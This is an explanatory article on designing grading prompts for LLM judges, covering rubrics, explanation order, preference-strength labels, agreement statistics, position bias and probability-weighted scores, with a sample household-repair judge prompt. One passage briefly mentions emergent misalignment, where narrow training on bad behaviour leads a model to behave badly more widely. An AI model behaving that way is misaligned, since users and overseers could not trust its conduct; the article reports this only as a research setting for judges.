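# Writing grading instructions for AI judges: criteria, explanations and preference-strength scales

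## What a grading prompt contains and how its reliability is measured

Large language models (LLMs) now grade much of what other LLMs write. Developers use the grades to rank chatbots on benchmarks, test models for unsafe behaviour and reward good answers during training. This practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread from 2023 onwards because open-ended answers are hard to grade any other way. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor test of a story or a piece of advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared how GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and human experts judged pairs of chatbot answers. When both judges named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of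 the time.

That result rested on a particular prompt. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades or compares answers, has nothing to go on except its training and the text in front of it, and people write that text in very different ways. The shortest version that works at all is about two lines long:

> Here is a question and an answer to it.  
> Rate the answer from 1 to 10.

Any capable model will reply with a number, but the prompt doesn't specify which qualities count. A rambling answer with the facts right could reasonably score above or below a concise one that gets a date wrong. The prompt also doesn't define the scores, so a 7 might be a good mark or a failing one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score two sets of deliberately competent answers from 1 to 10. The averages were 9.3 and 9.4, so most of the scale went unused. The prompt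 gives no instruction about reasons either, so one model may reply with only "8" and another with three paragraphs and a number somewhere inside them.

Many prompts in real use go only a little further. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a widely copied one that asks the judge to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, again on a scale of 1 to 10, where higher is better. This prompt lists the qualities to grade but still doesn't specify how much accuracy should outweigh detail or define what a 7 means.

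A fuller prompt can have up to six parts:

- The task tells the judge what it is looking at and what to do with it, for instance to grade a summary of a news article.
- Criteria are the separate qualities or requirements that the judge should look for.
- Level descriptions spell out what an answer must be like to earn each score. Criteria and level descriptions together make up the rubric.
- A reference answer shows the judge a response that deserves full marks.
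- The output order puts the reasons before the score (explain-first) or the score before any reasons (score-first).
- The output format fixes how the result must look, so that a program can find the score in the text.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used a template with all six in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Studies rarely use the same combination, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

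Prompts also differ in how many answers the judge sees. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two and can sometimes declare a tie; Gu and colleagues also describe a version with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 6 models takes 15 pairings per question and comparing 30 takes 435. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may drift when someone replaces the judge.

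The two settings are not interchangeable, because the answer with the higher score does not always win the comparison. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. A judge may even prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges' average scores for the two competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, which was not statistically significant overall, yet the same judges still picked winners.

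### Writing one token at a time

The dispute over whether a judge should explain its verdict before giving it depends on how language models generate text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Each token can therefore depend only on the text before it.

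A score-first judge therefore writes its score before any of its reasons, so the explanation can take account of the score but cannot have helped to produce it. An explain-first judge writes its reasons first, so they can affect the score. Experiments are needed to show whether they do, and whether the score is any better as a result. Yamauchi and colleagues used the same mechanism to get scores without reasons. They ended the prompt with the label that normally introduces the score, so the model wrote the score next.

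Reasoning modes blur the distinction between giving the score first and giving the explanation first. In these modes, the model reasons at length before its visible answer, so a judge whose visible answer begins with the score may already have written pages of reasons. Studies that compare the two orders need to report whether a reasoning mode was on.

Because of this step-by-step procedure, the judge has a probability for each possible score when it writes its score, and some methods use those probabilities instead of the single number. The procedure can also make scores vary at random. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At 0, it always takes the most probable token; at 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same judge can give the same answer an 8 today and a 7 tomorrow.

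### Repeatability, inter-judge agreement and human agreement

Papers on judge models use "reliability" to mean at least three different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Repeatability is how often one judge gives the same result when it grades the same material again. Yagubyan had two judges each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Around three in ten questions produced no differing verdicts, while 28% produced them in more than a fifth of trials. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers from trial to trial, and some judges are sensitive to order, so these figures probably reflect order effects as well as inconsistency on identical material.

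Inter-judge agreement is how closely the verdicts of different judge models match. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. The study is small and covers only two models from one company, but it shows that averaging out each judge's randomness still leaves considerable disagreement between judges.

Human agreement is how closely a judge's grades match those of people who graded the same answers. It is usually what the user of a judge wants to know, but it is limited by how much people disagree with each other. In Zheng and colleagues' data, experts agreed with each other 81% of the time when tied votes were excluded and 63% when they were included.

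A judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly repeatable and agrees perfectly with any other judge that does the same, but its scores are useless because they don't separate better answers from worse ones.

Measuring human agreement takes answers that people have already graded. Five collections come up repeatedly in the research on grading prompts:

- SummEval holds 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, which people rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
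- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, with about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of chatbot answers.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as the better, by the count of Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*.
- BiGGen-Bench covers nine kinds of task, such as reasoning and tool use, with detailed criteria that people wrote by hand.
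- HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and a separate list of physician-written criteria for each.

### Accuracy, correlation, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference verdict. It suits pairwise comparisons and pass-or-fail grades. It is too harsh on a ten-point scale, because a score of 8 counts as a complete miss when the reference score is 7.

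For scores, most studies report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the judge's scores and the human scores fall on a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither measures agreement. Suppose a person gives four essays 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the judge gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both correlations are 1, even though the judge scored every essay two points lower. A high correlation is good enough for ranking systems but not for a pass mark, because a judge that is always stricter by the same amount can correlate highly with people and still fail candidates they would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the error and checks agreement on pass or fail separately.

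Accuracy has a different problem, which is luck. If most answers are good, a judge and a person who both pass most answers will often agree whatever they have read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and $p_e$, the chance agreement, is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each grader uses each verdict. For example, a judge and a person might grade the same 100 answers, each pass 80, and give the same verdict on 80.

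| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 10 |

Two graders who each passed answers at random at that rate would both pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means the judge's agreement with the person is only three eighths of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows that the judge also failed only 10 of the 20 answers that the person failed. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also have agreed with this person on 80 answers, but its kappa would be 0. If the judge and the person had each passed 50 answers, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

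Reported kappa values vary a great deal with the material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, the median kappa between judge models and human experts was 0.78 across the ten studies that reported one. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, although the same judges had accuracies of 79% to 85%. The gap more likely comes from ties than from chance agreement, which is their explanation. Their accuracy figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them. Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap, because at the one-third level they use, an accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78, and they report 0.48. The original MT-Bench data also fit the tie explanation. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 66% of votes, which gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level.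 Before comparing accuracy figures for judges, it is therefore worth checking how each study handled ties.

Kappa in its basic form handles two graders and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, copes with missing grades, and can count a near miss as less serious than a wild one. Its formula, in the notation of Yamauchi and colleagues, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

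where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from the whole pile. For numerical scores the disagreement is usually the squared difference, so that a 4 against a 5 costs 1 and a 1 against a 5 costs 16. If grades of the same answer differ by 0.5 on this measure and random grades by 2.5, alpha is 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, random grading gives about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. A common convention treats anything below 0.667 as too weak to lean on.

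Papers use alpha to measure all three kinds of reliability, because the "graders" can be several people, several models or several runs of a single model. A reader therefore has to check which kind a paper reports. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o their full template and sampled five scores for each answer, alpha across the five was 0.908, and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of the items, and alpha between the study's two judges was 0.627.

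Agreement between judges can also mislead. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had three models and three people grade answers on a five-point scale. The models' alpha was 0.82 and the people's was 0.69, so the models agreed with each other more than the people did. But pairs of models correlated at about 0.83, while a model and a person correlated at only about 0.65. Noise in the human grades explains some of that drop. If one treats the two alphas as rough measures of noise, and supposes that models and people were grading the same underlying quality, a model and a person should correlate at about 0.75, the square root of 0.82 × 0.69. The observed correlation is lower, so the models seem to share some standard for a good answer that the people didn't hold. Agreement within a panel of model judges would not reveal this without human grades to compare against.

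### Position bias

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, for 24%. When the verdict did depend on the order, the judge nearly always favoured the answer shown first.

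Their remedy, now standard, is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. An alternative that needs only one judgment per comparison is to assign the order at random. This balances the bias across a large set of comparisons, but any single verdict may still be biased.

A verdict that changes after a swap might have changed anyway, through randomness. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two effects by also repeating some prompts unchanged. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on practically every repeat, even at temperature 1, but kept the same winner after a swap in only 76% of cases. The bias is therefore stable across repeats, so repeating a prompt unchanged cannot reveal it. Norman and colleagues found a more extreme case in Qwen 3 8B,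 a small open model from Alibaba. Of the judges they tested for consistency, it was both the most repeatable (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and the most biased by position. Its kappa was a poor 0.289 on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct answers.

Early studies mostly found that judges preferred the first answer, but the direction varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested three judges on SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed with the order or were otherwise inconsistent. In 794 of them it chose the second summary both times, and in one it chose the first both times. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on a software development benchmark. The bias was worst when the two answers were close in quality, which is when people most need a judge.

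Judging each pair in both orders therefore doubles the cost and also leaves some pairs without a winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured how often four judges, which could not declare a tie, picked the same slot in both orders. The rate ranged from 24% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The standard remedy counts each of those pairs as a tie, so DeepSeek-V3.1 would return a winner for fewer than half of the pairs it read.

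Stronger models tend to show less position bias, but they still show some. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. They measured position bias on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to trip up judges of instruction-following, at a temperature close to 0. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, while the MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The 14.7% came from MiniMax-M2.7, the latest release and one of the stronger judges, which had the highest accuracy of the eight on another dataset. Across all eight judges, higher accuracy on LLMBar went with fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.957), but the sample covers only two model families and one dataset.

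Yang and colleagues also tried to make an unreliable judge more accurate by asking it several times and taking a majority vote. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Voting helps when errors are independent, but here they were nearly identical from run to run. Yagubyan recommends repeated voting because the verdict from 11 trials matches the verdict from 50 trials 95% of the time. The two findings are compatible because Yagubyan measured agreement with the judge's own 50-trial verdict and had no human grades to check that verdict against.

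## The case for full instructions

Asking the same judge again doesn't correct its consistent errors, so people who build judges usually try changing its prompt. The most common advice is to write fuller instructions that state the criteria, require reasons before the verdict, and ask how much better the winner is. Each recommendation has its own argument, so a reader can accept one without the others.

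### Unstated criteria

A judge given no criteria still returns a verdict, so it must be using its own standard. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, object to prompts that ask which answer people would generally prefer, because preferences depend on the use. One developer may need answers that a child can read and another may want to know which model is funnier, but such a prompt doesn't tell the judge to check for either.

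Different judges also fill gaps in the instructions differently. Arena-Hard is a benchmark where a judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its developers (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) read through cases where GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed as judges. On some coding questions, Claude favoured the answer that taught the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo favoured the more practical one. The developers considered both interpretations valid. Arena-Hard's prompt defines helpfulness, relevance and concision, but doesn't specify whether the user wants to learn something or finish a job. The example therefore supports writing criteria for the task more than adding general virtues to the list.

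The same judge may also give different verdicts from call to call. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found low agreement between repeated samples on SummEval, and shifts caused by changes of wording that would mean nothing to a person. Missing criteria are one possible cause, but random sampling would produce some variation anyway, and Yamauchi and colleagues' explain-first GPT-4o judge was just as repeatable on BiGGen-Bench without its criteria. A judge without criteria can therefore apply the same standard every time, but one that its user never chose, which seems a more serious problem than inconsistency.

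People agree more when they share a criterion, too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar around a single criterion, whether an answer follows the instruction. Their expert annotators agreed 94% of the time, against 63% and 66% in two earlier datasets where annotators judged overall preference. Part of that gap arose because the researchers discarded or rewrote pairs that had no objectively better answer.

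### Reasons before the verdict

The argument for explain-first prompts depends on the order in which a model writes. A popular template from 2023 asked for two scores on the first line and an explanation below them. Wang, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) that an explanation written after the scores can't support them. Their replacement kept the same four criteria and ten-point scale but put the explanation first.

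Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, accept the premise but draw a weaker conclusion. They advise always asking the judge for an explanation, but they found no clear advantage to having it before or after the score. They guess that a judge that has to explain its score tends to pick one that is easy to defend, and that scores close to people's are easier to defend. If so, asking for an explanation could help even when it comes after the score. The order matters only for the stronger claim that the explanation itself informs the score.

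That stronger claim is most plausible when the judge has to work something out. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was judging seemed to mislead it. The researchers had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, once in each order. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. That fell to 6 when the prompt made it reason step by step, and to 3 when it also had a reference solution. Twenty judgments is a very small sample, but the size of the drop helps explain why some prompts now make the judge solve the problem before it reads the answers.

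Builders also want explanations because a person can read them and spot a bad verdict. That benefit depends on whether the explanation reflects what decided the verdict.

### Graded verdicts

A preference-strength label records which answer won and by how much. Suppose two new models are each compared with the same baseline on ten questions. The first wins six narrowly and loses four badly, while the second wins six easily and loses four narrowly. With verdicts of "A" or "B", both models score 6 to 4. If a large difference counts double, the first loses 6 to 8 and the second wins 12 to 4. Arena-Hard's developers say they use five labels so that a big loss counts against a model more than a small one, which they found effective in separating models.

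A choice between two verdicts carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The judge reaches that maximum only if it uses all five labels equally often. If it calls every winner "slightly better" and never declares a tie, its verdicts carry no more information than "A" or "B" would.

Strength labels such as "slightly better" might also help identify unreliable verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of 80 questions when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, a chatbot of similar quality, but on only 4 of 80 when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B. Reversals were common when GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by a point or less, and much rarer when they differed by three or more. If the judge uses "slightly better" for the close cases, a user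 could send those to a person and trust the rest.

### From mark schemes to judge prompts

Examination boards give markers written mark schemes so that a script earns roughly the same mark whoever reads it. Developers of automatic scoring for written test answers kept human marks as their standard. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes the usual test as how closely a model's scores match human ratings, on measures such as percent agreement and kappa. Like examination boards, researchers studying machine-written text gave their annotators definitions of each quality they were rating, and the writers of the first judge prompts borrowed from those definitions.

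*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) draws on instructions written for human graders. Its definition of a coherent summary quotes a question from the Document Understanding Conferences, where human assessors graded summaries. Its prompt also includes an instruction to keep the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a person at a screen.

A G-Eval prompt begins with a task and one criterion, both written by people, and a scale from 1 to 5. Before grading, the researchers add the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes short evaluation steps under it. For coherence, the model wrote that the judge should find the article's main points, check that the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and then assign a score. The same steps go into the prompt for every summary. The prompt ends with a form for "scores ONLY", so the judge reads general steps but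 writes no reasons about the summary it is grading. Liu and colleagues call the steps a "chain of thought", a phrase that other papers use for reasoning about an individual answer.

The generated steps seem to matter little. Without them, GPT-4's average correlation with human scores on SummEval fell from 0.514 to 0.500. Chiang and Lee tried them with ChatGPT and found improvements on three of SummEval's four qualities and a decline on the fourth, fluency. They note that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. Even so, *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) still uses the format to grade dialogue.

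Kim and colleagues trained a judge, Prometheus, to explain its scores. It receives a question, an answer, a rubric with one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth 5, so it doesn't have to solve the task itself. It writes feedback, then "[RESULT]", then a whole-number score. For the training data, they wrote 50 rubrics by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000, and generated 100,000 graded answers, with equal numbers at each score so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour one. Yamauchi and colleagues used the same feedback-then-score layout with BiGGen-Bench, whose rubrics are specific to each question. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several later judges built around explicit rubrics, including a multilingual version of Prometheus.

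A full rubric did not make a weak model a good judge, however. On 45 custom rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897 and GPT-4's at 0.882, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlated at only 0.392. In 2023, at least, the method needed either a strong model or one trained to grade.

### Arena-Hard's prompt, step by step

Arena-Hard brings all three recommendations together in a pairwise comparison. The prompt, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) print in full in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, takes the judge through these steps:

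1. Write your own answer to the user's question before judging either assistant's.
2. Compare both answers with your own, and identify and correct any mistakes.
3. Consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. "Helpful" means that the answer responds correctly or follows the instructions. If the question is ambiguous, asking for clarification is better than guessing.
4. Consider creativity and novelty "when needed".
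5. Look for important information that the answers leave out.
6. After the explanation, give one of five verdicts: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. Each has a short code in double square brackets, and a sample last line shows how to write it.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, making 1,000 judgments per model. The developers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score. The difference between two chatbots' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

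The wording lists the criteria in sequence but doesn't rank them, so a judge has to decide whether a concise answer with a small error beats a rambling correct one. It also doesn't define "significantly". Claude 3 Opus rarely used that label and treated many errors as minor, whereas GPT-4-Turbo marked answers down heavily when an error led to a wrong result. The two judges' verdicts were within one label of each other 80% of the time.

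Writing an answer first doesn't guarantee a careful check either. In a sample judgment from the paper, the user wants a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. Both assistants declare four beats to the bar, but one puts two beats in each bar and the other puts three. The judge writes its own tune, but then compares the assistants' tunes only with each other and reports no significant mistakes. Counting the beats would have caught the error, though one example can't show how often this happens.

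### A complete example

The following prompt is an original example for a service that answers questions about household repairs. It states its priorities and defines its labels.

> You will read a question about a household repair and two answers to it, A and B. The person asking has basic tools and no training, and wants the problem fixed today. Decide which answer would serve that person better.
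>
> First, write two or three sentences on what a good answer to this question must contain. Do this before you assess A or B.
>
> Then compare the answers on these criteria, listed from most to least important:
>
> 1. Safety: the answer warns about any step that could injure someone or damage the home, and says when to call a professional.
> 2. Correctness: the steps would fix the problem described.
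> 3. Completeness: the answer includes every step and tool the person needs.
> 4. Clarity: a person with no training could follow it.
>
> A real difference on one criterion outweighs any difference on the criteria below it. Do not give credit for length, formatting or a friendly tone in themselves.
>
> For each criterion, write one or two sentences comparing A and B, and point to the passages that support your view.
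>
> After the comparison, choose one label:
>
> - A_MUCH_BETTER: B has a fault that could cause harm or leave the problem unfixed, and A has no such fault.
> - A_SLIGHTLY_BETTER: A is better, but the description above does not apply.
> - TIE: you have no good reason to recommend one over the other.
> - B_SLIGHTLY_BETTER: B is better, but the description below does not apply.
> - B_MUCH_BETTER: A has a fault that could cause harm or leave the problem unfixed, and B has no such fault.
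>
> End with a single line in exactly this form, and write nothing after it:
>
> VERDICT: label
>
> Question: {question}  
> Answer A: {answer_a}  
> Answer B: {answer_b}

The description of the person asking guards against the kind of split that Arena-Hard's developers saw, where one judge rewarded teaching and another rewarded practicality. The order of priority stops the judge from excusing a missing safety warning because the prose is clearer. This order is a blunt rule, and "real difference" still leaves room for judgment, but without the rule each judge would decide for itself how much each criterion matters.

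Writing down what a good answer needs gives the judge something to check against before a confident wrong answer can mislead it. This is a less demanding version of Arena-Hard's first step. Requiring the judge to cite passages under each criterion should make it harder to form a general impression and then justify it.

The sentence about length and tone addresses two known weaknesses of AI judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Zeng and colleagues filled most of LLMBar with polished answers that don't follow the instruction, because such answers mislead judges.

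Defining the labels should keep lenient and harsh judges from using "much better" to mean different things. Allowing a tie means the judge doesn't have to invent a preference. The fixed last line guards against verdicts that a program can't read. In Zheng and colleagues' position-bias test, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 returned between 1% and 4% of their verdicts in the wrong format.

The prompt deliberately doesn't tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, because the 2023 template that Wang and colleagues tested included that instruction and GPT-4 still changed its result on those 37 of 80 questions. Anyone using this prompt should run it with the answers in both orders.

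### Predictions

If unstated criteria cause grading errors, adding criteria written for the task should bring a judge's grades closer to those of people who care about the same things. Adding general words such as "helpful" should improve the match less. Task-specific criteria should also make different judge models agree with each other more.

With the same rubric, prompts that ask for an explanation before the score should work better than prompts that ask for the score first, most clearly on maths, code and other material where the judge has to work something out. The advantage should shrink when a reasoning mode is on, because the judge then reasons before scoring with either prompt. If asking for reasons after the score helps as much as asking before it, that result fits Chiang and Lee's guess about defensible scores better than Wang and colleagues' argument from word order.

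Verdicts of "much better" should match people's choices more often than verdicts of "slightly better", and should more often stay the same when the order of the pair is reversed. Five labels should also need fewer comparisons than two labels to rank models equally accurately. A judge that gives nearly every pair the same strength would fail both tests, even if its explanations sounded sensible.

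## The case for short instructions and scores read from probabilities

Some people who build judges do almost the opposite. They ask a brief question, take the score without any reasons, and use the probabilities behind that score to see how close the call was. For the household-repair service, the whole prompt might be:

> A person with basic tools and no training asked the question below. How well would this answer help them fix the problem? Reply with one number from 1 (useless) to 9 (excellent).
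>
> Question: {question}  
> Answer: {answer}  
> Score:

The argument for the short question is that a capable model has already learned from training what people usually mean by "helpful" or "coherent". A rubric is one person's attempt to put that knowledge into words, and may leave something out or give a minor point too much weight. It also adds wording, which Stureborg and colleagues found can shift a score for no good reason.

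The argument for using the probabilities is that the judge computes them anyway. A label such as "slightly better" reduces the judge's uncertainty to one of a few phrases. The score distribution shows it in much finer detail and requires only one token of output.

Writing short instructions and reading scores from probabilities are separate proposals. A builder could write a long rubric and still read scores from probabilities, so evidence for using probabilities does not necessarily support short instructions.

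### From score probabilities to a weighted mean

The usual method has four steps:

1. End the prompt at the point where the score belongs, so that the next token is the score.
2. Get the probability of each possible score at that point. Providers usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are easy to convert back.
3. Ignore tokens that aren't scores, and divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.
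4. Multiply each score by its probability and add the results.

For a scale from 1 to $K$, where $p_k$ is the original probability of the token for score $k$, the result is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k}$$

The third step is easy to forget. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probabilities in G-Eval's version of the method may not add up to 1, because some probability goes to other tokens. Suppose a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.54, 8 a probability of 0.36, and the word "The" the remaining 0.10. The third step gives a result of 7.40, but leaving it out gives 6.66, which is lower than either score.

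The next example shows what the weighted mean adds when a judge grades two answers separately.

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.45 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 7 | 6.60 |

At temperature 0 the judge gives both answers a 7, so they tie, although A came close to an 8 and B came close to a 6. If the software instead drew one score for each answer at random from these probabilities, A would score higher 67% of the time and tie with B the other 33%.

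Liu, James and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgeMoE* that the mean score gives the smallest expected squared error if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often people give each score. The most likely score is the better choice if only exact matches count. Their experiments don't establish that judges' score probabilities are calibrated, so users would have to check this. The mean also discards information. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 has the same mean as one that is certain of 2.

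The same approach works for a yes-or-no question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". The resulting score ranks a case where the judge is 51% sure of "yes" below one where it is 99% sure, even though the judge answers "yes" in both.

Probability-weighted mean scores are common in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. If the judge gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, the recorded score is 34. The code in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes a check for refusals, which tests whether the probability the judge gives to numbers reaches a threshold,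 set to 0.25 by default. Without such a check, a score could look precise even when the judge would most likely have refused and gave numbers only a small probability.

### Why the mean beats the most likely score

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the two ways of extracting a score on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. Each judge scored answers one at a time, scored two answers in one prompt, and picked the better of two, with and without writing a short explanation first. The weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 comparisons, counting RewardBench's four categories separately. The comparisons share judges and test questions, so they are far from independent, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

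The gains were large when the judges scored answers one at a time, from 1 to 9, without explaining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, weighted mean | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
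| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Ties explain nearly all of this gain. A judge earned one point for scoring the right answer higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the wrong answer higher. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the weighted mean was right 72% of the time. Replacing half a point with 0.72 on 17% of the pairs should add about 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs and the mean was right on 69% of those, which predicts a gain of 6.7 points. The actual gain was 7.1. Where the most likely scores did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. The most likely scores still tied often when the scale had 99 levels.

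These tests favour a method that avoids ties, because every pair used to measure accuracy has a winner. For MT-Bench, the researchers kept only the 1,132 comparisons on which the human judges agreed unanimously. In ordinary use, some answers are equally good, but a weighted mean will nearly always rank one above the other. The researchers partly addressed this by also measuring squared error on all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those on which the judges disagreed. GPT-4o's error was 0.097 with the mean and 0.145 with the most likely score. As another safeguard, Wang, Song and colleagues suggest calling a pair a tie when the scores differ by less than a small threshold.

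Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a risk-averse mean, which lowers an answer's score according to how far its possible scores spread below the mean. An answer equally likely to get a 3 or a 9 then ranks below one that is certain to get a 6. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B and made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

Probabilities can also help with position bias. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, even if the judge gave one verdict a much higher probability than the other. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and B a probability of 0.6 in the other. Adding the probabilities across both orders gives A 1.3 and B 0.7, so A wins. When Llama-3.1-8B explained its choice and could declare a tie, adding the probabilities raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7%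 to 73.1%. It also slightly raised the squared error, because the method names a winner even when the evidence is weak.

Wang, Song and colleagues measured consistency rather than accuracy, counting how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its own pairwise verdict. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 23.3% with ordinary five-point scores, 17.1% with weighted means on the same scale, and 14.9% with their full method, which also uses a 100-point scale. They counted two equal scores as a conflict whenever the pairwise verdict named a winner, so part of the improvement probably comes from having fewer ties.

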